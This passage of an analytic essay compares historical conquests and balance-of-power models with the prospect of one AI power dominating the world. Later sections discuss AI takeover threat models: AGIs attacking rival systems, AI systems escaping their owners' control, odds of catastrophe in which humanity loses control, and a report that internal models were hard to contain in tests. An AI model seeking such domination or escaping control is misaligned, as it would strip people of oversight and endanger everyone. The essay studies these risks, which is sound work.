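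Rome is also a problem for the theory. The weaker Greek states called it in from outside, and the sea protected it from the kings they feared. In the model, such a power preserves the balance because it never wants the land for itself. England behaved roughly this way in Europe, but Rome did not in Greece. The theory explains what such an outsider can do for a threatened state, but the state still has to guess whether the power it calls in will want the land.

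### Simulated states

Equations become hard to solve when there are many states with different neighbours. Researchers can instead simulate the states on a map, as Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues did using hexagons. In an agent-based model, each simulated state follows a few rules of its own, and the researchers observe what happens.

*Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011) uses a simulation to study overconfidence. Its states decide whether to fight partly by comparing strengths, and each has a *confidence factor*. A state with a factor above 1 overestimates its strength. The researchers varied the size of the map, whether it had edges, the number of states at the start (10, 50 or 100), how decisively strength determined the winner, and how much confidence differed between states. They ran each of the 162 combinations 50 times.

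In most runs of the simulation, only one state remained at the end. Overconfident states did best as long as wars used up fairly few resources, presumably because they took chances that states that judged their strength more accurately did not take. But the rules for ending a run affect how we should read these results. A run ended when only one state was left or after 50 steps without fighting. Early modern Europe would have met neither condition for centuries, because its states kept fighting without any one of them conquering the rest. The simulation shows that repeated conquest can easily produce a single survivor, but it was not designed to measure how often this happens in history.

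Another simulation, described in *A Life-Cycle Model of Human Social Groups Produces a U-Shaped Distribution* (2015), ended differently. Small groups merge into larger ones, which usually win wars because they have more people. After about 100 simulated years, the merged groups spread quickly and dominated the rest, but the map then contained many small groups and some very large ones for hundreds of years. In the model, a group's chance of victory rises in proportion to its size. The researchers expect that a stronger effect of size, which they consider more realistic for modern war, would produce this pattern faster and favour the large groups more.

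The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman asked why wars differ so much in size. The mathematician Lewis Richardson had found that they follow a power law, which means that they have no typical size and become rarer at a steady rate as they get deadlier. For example, if a war that kills ten times as many people is one-third as common, that ratio holds from thousands of deaths to millions.

Cederman (2003), in *Modeling the size of wars*, reproduced this pattern with simulated states that conquer one another while technology changes. A new technology can make attack easier, leading a state to reconsider whether it is safe to leave a neighbour alone. Once it attacks, other states have to reconsider too, and the war can spread even without alliances. Cederman compares this to a sandpile, where most falling grains shift very little sand but one occasionally starts an avalanche.

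His model is about the size of wars, so it doesn't show how often one state absorbs the rest. It does suggest that a long series of limited wars is poor evidence that the next one will also be limited. Qin's neighbours had centuries of experience with wars that left all the great powers standing.

Models that let large states break up give a less one-sided picture. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022) simulates 3,000 years in two-year steps, starting with small farming states on the Nile, in the Fertile Crescent and on the Yellow River, surrounded by nomads and unorganized land. States can annex neighbours and can also collapse, while nomads can form confederations and extort payments from states. In Gavrilets, Anderson and Turchin's *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, villages combine through war into chiefdoms and states, which continually grow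 and suddenly collapse. Large states last longer in that model if people accept a clear rule about who succeeds the ruler.

These results depend heavily on whether the programmer allows secession, how much size helps in battle, and when the program stops. There are also few models to compare. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a November 2026 review of mathematical approaches to history, found only 13 works whose main contribution was a formal model, and some of those are about population or wealth.

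### Winning a system and keeping it

The victors' rule lasted from less than two decades to more than six centuries.

| Victor | Period of control | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assyria | Egypt and Babylonia together, from 671 to the 650s BCE | Revolt and civil war, then invasion | Four large kingdoms |
| Persia | 525 to about 330 BCE | Invasion by Alexander | His generals divided the empire |
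| Qin | 221 to 206 BCE | Revolt soon after the First Emperor's death | The Han reunited China |
| Rome | Egypt from 30 BCE to the 640s CE | Division, then Germanic invasions in the west and Arab conquest of Syria and Egypt | Several kingdoms in the west; Arab rule in Syria and Egypt |
| Tokugawa shoguns | 1603 to 1868 | Revolt by two domains after foreign ships forced Japan to open its ports | A more centralized Japan |

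In Levine and Modica's larger sample, the five hegemonies lasted about 400 years on average and the ten periods of balance about 370. But they used historians' conventional dates, which put three Chinese dynasties into one period and divide a long Indian balance into four. The sample also leaves out empires as brief as Qin's, so 400 years overestimates how long a new conqueror will last.

Outside powers seem to have been better at ending empires than at preventing them. They helped bring down four of the five victors in the table, although in Japan they mainly exposed the shogun's weakness. Only Qin fell entirely to its own subjects. Even after an empire has absorbed every rival it knows about, new enemies like the Medes can form beyond its border.

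Invaders usually did best against an empire that was already in trouble at home. Levine and Modica argue that a hegemony's security depends on how strong it is at its weakest, so a state that is always fairly strong should outlast one that is sometimes much stronger and sometimes helpless. Empires were often weakest during successions. Assyrian princes fought over the throne before Nineveh fell, and Qin collapsed within four years of its founder's death. Persia survived a similar crisis in 522 BCE, when it had no strong foreign rival.

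The methods that win control of a system may also be wrong for governing it. Qin needed further conquest to keep rewarding its people with land, so it had much less to offer them after 221 BCE. Rome, Persia and the Tokugawa lasted longer, and they left much of local government to local people. Kaufman and colleagues expect empires to face more revolts where people are strongly attached to their own community, as the Babylonians were under Assyria.

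The Han kept many of Qin's institutions and ruled for about four centuries, though with lighter burdens at first, so Qin's fall doesn't show that direct rule was a mistake. *Growing Sovereignty* (Cederman and Girardin 2005) describes the choice between direct and indirect rule as a trade-off between geographic and organizational distance. A ruler who governs directly has to supervise distant places, while one who governs through local lords has help there but more people between the court and the taxpayer. The Tokugawa governed through local lords, two of whom eventually overthrew them.

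Conquered states seldom regained lasting independence, even after the empire that absorbed them fell. Babylon recovered its independence from Assyria, and Egypt recovered its own from both Assyria and Persia. But the six kingdoms that Qin conquered did not return as lasting independent states, even though Qin's dynasty lasted only fifteen years. Neither did the Macedonian and Seleucid kingdoms.

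## What the cases imply about AI and the balance of power

As of late 2026, several companies, mainly in the United States and China, build the most advanced AI systems, and none controls the others. If several states or firms come to hold much stronger systems, will they remain independent, or will one absorb or control the rest? Discussions of such systems usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence, which would far surpass people in every field.

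A state with much better AI might dictate its rivals' foreign policy without annexing them, so control matters as well as absorption. Such control would be hegemony on Watson's scale.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantages

Much of this debate uses two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

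Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton could be a world empire, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. By that standard, none of the conquerors in the earlier sections created a singleton even within its own system, because each eventually faced a threat it could not prevent.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines an actor as having a *decisive strategic advantage* if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor might choose not to use this ability, so having it does not guarantee a singleton. A singleton could also form by treaty without anyone ever having had such an advantage. The advantage is also relative. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology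 that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from hunter-gatherer bands into chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organizations. The historical cases only partly support this trend. China fits it well, but western Europe broke up after Rome and never reunited, and there are far more independent states today than in 1945. International organizations are also weak evidence about conquest, since their members joined by agreement.

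### The argument from history

The argument that one AI power might absorb the rest has three premises:

1. Threatened states do not reliably stop the strongest state from dominating them.
2. They are more likely to fail when they cannot copy the leader in time, when each gain makes the next one easier, when they do not act together, and when no outside power can help them.
3. Advanced AI may create these conditions.

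The first premise is the safest because it requires only that balancing has sometimes failed, although how often it has failed is disputed. The second rests on five systems, in which the conditions often occurred together. The third is a claim about AI, so evidence about Qin or Rome cannot establish it.

If all three premises are true, we shouldn't count on AI powers to check one another automatically. But it doesn't follow that one power will probably win, since the premises don't establish how strong the conditions will be or how long they will last.

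### Can rivals copy the leader?

Rivals can copy some of the leader's work quickly. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come from China and are some months behind the best public American models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index. Prussia took about seven years to rebuild its army and turn on Napoleon, so this lag looks short by comparison.

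The gap between public models may be misleading, however. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Rivals can't download these models or train on their answers. Outsiders don't know how far apart the internal models are, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. But Axios also reported that the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests, which makes it doubtful that their owners could use them to control anyone else.

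Copying a method is also of limited use without the computers to run it. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent, though these figures date from May 2025 and may have changed. The United States has since tightened its controls on advanced chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used foreign data centres to get around earlier controls.

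Qin's rivals knew what reforms they needed but kept losing the land and people they needed to carry them out. Chip controls might have a similar effect on China without a war. They are less damaging than losing a province, though, because China can still build its own chips, and the controls give it a strong reason to.

Segal adds that Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to lead in some part of the AI industry and depend less on Washington and Beijing. If AI systems become good enough to improve themselves rapidly, he thinks these middle powers will never catch up.

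### How long a lead has to last

A six-month lead means little if AI improves slowly, but it could be enormous if a century's worth of progress happens in a few years. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) makes this argument by analogy with the industrial era. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thought Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. By that estimate, a 30-year lead would have been enough for world domination. If AI makes progress 10 times faster, the equivalent lead would be three years, and if it makes progress 100 times faster, about four months.

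He later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose the leading company has 10 secret ideas and its rivals can discover 10 ideas a year, which puts them a year behind. If progress then speeds up tenfold, the rivals can discover those 10 ideas in about five weeks, and the leader would need 100 secret ideas to stay a year ahead. It will struggle to find that many if most of its progress comes from public research.

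Kokotajlo concluded that faster progress automatically shortens leads, which makes domination less likely when many groups contribute to that progress. He still thought a company responsible for 30 percent of the important research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably get a decisive advantage. In the discussion afterward, he also accepted that power might depend on how many ideas a group has rather than how many months ahead it is. If so, the correction weakens his original argument less than it first seems to.

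The timing also depends on how fast a leader can turn its lead into an attack. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AGIs, one of which starts later. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. Only one survives if:

attack time < lag time + defence time

Attack time and defence time are how long each system needs to plan and carry out its move. Lag time is how much later the second system starts.

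| Attack time | Lag time | Defence time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days | 15 days | Both survive |
| 30 days | 20 days | 15 days | Only the leader survives |
| 30 days | 90 days | 1 day | Only the leader survives |

In the last row, the second system can defend thirty times as fast as the leader can attack, but it starts too late. In one of the paper's examples, the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92 percent.

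Real contenders, unlike those in the model, already have armies, cyber defences and, in some cases, nuclear weapons, which an attacker would have to overcome even if its target had no AGI. The model also assumes that any attack on an undefended rival succeeds, that the two sides can't bargain, and that nobody else can join in. It shows why a short lag might matter, but it doesn't cover whether a coalition could stop the leader or how long a real attack would take.

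People who expect several AI powers to last argue that a six-month lead may be too short to leave rivals permanently behind. If an AI company needs three to six months to train each new model, the leader can complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals reach the same stage. That is especially true if each round takes more computing power than the last and yields less. A leader whose AI could improve itself in days, without training a new model from scratch, would be much more dangerous.

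### Growth instead of conquest

In the historical cases, states that became dominant usually did so by taking land and people from others. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country with advanced AI could become dominant through economic growth alone. Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI.

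When two countries grow at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. AGI might change this, because a country could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would then produce still more output. Davidson illustrates this *superexponential* growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, with the equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time, and k sets the speed of growth. Suppose A's economy starts at 2 units and B's at 1, and k is 0.1. After four periods, A has 10 units and B has about 1.7. A started twice as large as B and is now six times as large, although both followed the same rule and A took nothing from B. The equation gives A infinite output one period later, so it can describe only part of a real country's growth. In the terms used earlier, growth has become cumulative without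 conquest. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

Trade among other countries makes it harder for one country to outgrow them all. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded freely among themselves, their combined economy would grow faster than the American one. Davidson therefore thinks a country needs more than half of world output to leave the others behind. There is some precedent for a shift large enough to do this. Britain's share of the world economy grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

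No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be costly at first. Davidson thinks a country might accept a few bad months in exchange for lasting dominance, or threaten to cut off trade to get a favourable trade deal.

He finds the spread of technology a harder problem. Rivals can buy a robot and take it apart, hire away the leader's staff, steal its files, or train their own models on its models' answers. American companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If an American AI helped German workers build robots in German factories, both those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. To stop this, a government would have to block a huge amount of profitable trade, against the wishes of its own companies.

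Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states. The November 2026 rule is a step in this direction, though its immediate purpose is narrower.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay replies that leaks will become rare once AI systems do the research, because no human employees will know the secrets. The commenter thinks that with a large enough head start, even a small country could then outgrow everyone else, unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. An attack or an embargo would clearly be balancing, so this argument is about what might happen if nobody balances. Davidson also deliberately leaves out military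 intervention. His argument therefore counts against the view that domination requires conquest, but not against the view that rivals will fight before they fall too far behind.

Still, growth gives rivals less reason to fight early than conquest does. Nobunaga's neighbours attacked him after he took Mino and marched on Kyoto. A country that only grows faster than its neighbours hasn't invaded anyone, and for a while they may be getting richer too.

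A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so whoever first collected a large share of the rest would be very hard to catch. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of these resources, and its rivals would have strong reasons to stop it.

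### Would the others combine?

People who expect several AI powers to last often argue that the weaker ones will form coalitions against a leader. Highly capable AI systems should be able to see the danger from a leader while the others are still stronger combined. If growth slows as systems approach the limits of technology, the others may catch up and the balance may last.

The cases give reason to doubt that better advice would lead rulers to balance. Many Chinese and Greek rulers saw the danger and still left other states to resist it. A better adviser might help a ruler see when to join an alliance, but it might also help the ruler work out exactly how long it is safe to wait.

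If Segal's figures still hold, all other countries together have a third as much computing power as the United States, so on this measure even a perfect alliance among them could not match it. But the American share belongs to several companies that compete fiercely. If the contenders are companies rather than countries, several of them together might outmatch the leader. The same figures could therefore describe either a system with one dominant power or a fairly even contest.

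Kokotajlo also replies that a coalition to share AI research would be harder to organize than an ordinary embargo, because progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that succeeded would also be a new project that might gain a decisive advantage itself. The Aztec empire began this way, as an alliance of three cities formed to defeat a stronger one.

Members of a winning bloc would then have to worry about one another. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of this might keep the first bloc from forming. He thinks a shared ideology, a strong government, or promises that AI made impossible to break could overcome that fear.

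AI might change alliances most by letting states make binding promises. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that two countries could agree on a treaty and design all their military and police AI to obey it. Each would need to inspect the other's systems well enough to be sure that those systems obey the treaty. If this worked, it would overcome the distrust that ruined many earlier coalitions. But it requires a much better understanding of AI systems than anyone has now.

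Rivals must also know who is ahead before they can unite against a leader. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a state whose secret superintelligence project is discovered. The state makes small concessions to calm its rivals and uses the extra months to finish the project. Foreign governments first inspected the sites of the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme two years after a defector revealed it. Qin similarly gained time by taking territory in small steps. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders who can see one still don't know what its computers can do.

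### Nuclear weapons

In the four absorptions, a state whose army had lost could do little more to hurt the victor. A state with nuclear weapons can still destroy the victor's cities after its army has lost. This strongly suggests that states with nuclear weapons will stay independent, but the case is weaker for other states.

Nuclear deterrence also raises the standard for a decisive strategic advantage. A state that can destroy its rivals cannot dominate them if they can destroy it too. It would need some way to disable their weapons before launch, such as a cyberattack, or to intercept them with a very good missile defence. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that those who have superintelligence will completely dominate those who don't. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* similarly says that one state may become able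 to disable the others' arsenals with little retaliation. A leader would have to be very confident to attempt this, since even a small failure could kill millions of their own people.

A state with superior technology may also be unwilling to do what winning requires. The United States was far more advanced than the Taliban and still left Afghanistan in 2021. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains Bostrom's view that many of the reasons for such restraint might not apply to an AI. For example, most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued each extra unit of resources equally would accept if the odds were slightly better than even.

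Deterrence could also make the transition more dangerous. If a government learned that its nuclear weapons would be useless within three months, it might threaten war, sabotage the leading project or strike first. Nuclear weapons make absorption less likely, but in some cases the result might be nuclear war instead.

Nuclear weapons protect a state less well against a rival's economic growth than against invasion. A nuclear-armed state that produced 1 percent of the world's output could still deter an invasion, but it might depend on the leading power for medicine, software and much else. Hegemony therefore seems easier to achieve than empire in a nuclear world.

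### Firms and AI systems as contenders

Most of the historical contenders were governments with territory and armies. The leading AI companies have neither, and they operate under laws that governments can enforce. Segal reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. In China, the Communist Party is clearly in charge. The first absorption might therefore be a state taking control of its own AI companies, which would leave fewer, larger contenders in the contest between states.

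AI companies have money and expertise that governments lack. Segal reports that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Kokotajlo thinks a company would be more likely to take over its government from inside, through lobbying and activism, than to fight it. This would resemble Ieyasu's rise more than Qin's, since Ieyasu was already a member of the council that was supposed to protect Hideyoshi's heir.

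Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the whole world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. If it then acquired $1 trillion worth of robots, factories and other physical capital that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson at first thought monthly doubling unlikely, because he expected each doubling to take about a year immediately after AGI. He later thought it more plausible if AI had already improved its own software a great deal. The company would also have to keep its government from interfering throughout, which seems at least as hard as the engineering.

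Absorption is easier among firms than among states because one firm can buy another or hire its staff without violence. But antitrust law may forbid it, a protection the kingdom of Han did not have.

If the contenders are AI systems acting on their own goals, some common causes of failed alliances disappear. Takeda Shingen's death broke up the coalition against Nobunaga, but an AI that can copy itself need not die. The same is true of the strongest AI, so its rivals would have no succession crisis to exploit.

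Human independence would then be a separate question from the balance among machines. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each AGI has a 10 percent chance of having goals that match humanity's. If a single AGI wins, it has a 10 percent chance of being friendly. If many survive, about a tenth would be friendly and might protect people, perhaps by forming coalitions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore tentatively prefer several AI powers, but they recognize that wars between those powers could kill people. Competition might also favour systems that spend nothing on human welfare.

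An AI that escapes its owner's control has a partial precedent in Rome, where victorious armies became loyal to their commanders and helped destroy the republic. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives one person's rough guesses at the odds of this kind of disaster. It puts the chance that the leading project tries to dominate at two in three, and the chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe at one in four. Otherwise, the project tries to preserve several powers, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is three in four. Overall, this gives about a 17 percent chance of one dominant nation, 25 percent of several, and 58 percent of a catastrophe in which every human contender loses because humanity dies or loses control.

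### No one left outside

Europe's threatened states received help from Britain, Russia and others at the edge of the system or beyond it. A contest over AI would involve the whole world, so no outside power could join late with fresh resources. Levine and Modica's theory would predict hegemony in such a system, because in their model only strong outsiders prevent it.

This is the difference that most clearly favours a single winner, but it may matter less than it seems because not every country will join the contest at the start. India or the European Union might stay out of a struggle between the United States and China and then support the weaker side. To help, they would need computing power, money or something else the weaker side lacked, and the gap between them and the leaders may be growing.

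### Would a modern victor fall?

The earlier empires fell to succession disputes, disloyal officials, rebellious subjects and outside enemies. Advanced AI might remove all of these causes.

Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this case in *AGI and Lock-in*, which MacAskill summarizes. They call a feature of the world *locked in* at a particular time if there was real uncertainty about its long-run future before then and much less afterward. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, a war might determine which of two countries leads the world, even if the winner's government later changes a great deal.

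MacAskill asks us to imagine a power that already dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution forever. It could:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give that AGI control of the police and armed forces, or make all military and police AI obey it.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no accident or attack could destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals.

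After the First Emperor died, his officials could keep his laws but not his authority, and the Qin general Zhang Han joined the rebels because he feared the court. An army of machines that could not disobey would not change sides. With AI, a ruler could also live much longer or leave power to a copy of himself. MacAskill answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops.

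In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson responds to an earlier book by MacAskill, but his objections also apply to part of this argument. He argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values still change. Software can last forever in principle, but he says it changes and decays in practice. He adds that immortality doesn't let anyone take over the world, since many immortal beings could compete. Hanson thinks the argument depends on one AI quickly becoming far stronger than everyone else, which he doubts.

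Finnveden and his co-authors partly answer the point about changing values, since ordinary organizations cannot consult an exact copy of their founders. But such a copy would help only if its makers had given it the right goals and could tell when a later version had drifted. An AGI's values might be spread across many habits, as people's seem to be, rather than stored in a separate list that others could check. The copy would also have to apply old rules to situations its makers never imagined.

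A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objects that actors who lock themselves in will lose to those who can still change. This seems right while there are competitors, but the objection is much weaker once a single power has removed them, the situation MacAskill describes. Bostrom likewise thinks that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other technology let it prevent every internal challenge. A bad one would be especially hard to correct because no better-run state could overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or show its people an alternative.

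The short lives of some empires are therefore poor evidence that a victor with reliable AGI would fall, though they are better evidence about a victor without it. If Axios's report is accurate, the strongest models of late 2026 are already hard to control, and a state could become powerful enough to win before its AI was reliable enough to help it stay in power. It might then be unable to rely on its AI systems, much as Qin could not rely on its frightened generals.

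Technology could also lock in a balance of power. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that if defence became permanently easier than attack, for example between distant star systems, each power might keep whatever it held at the start. AI-enforced treaties could have a similar effect on Earth. Weaker powers would then survive indefinitely but might stay weak, because the initial division of territory and resources would be very hard to change.
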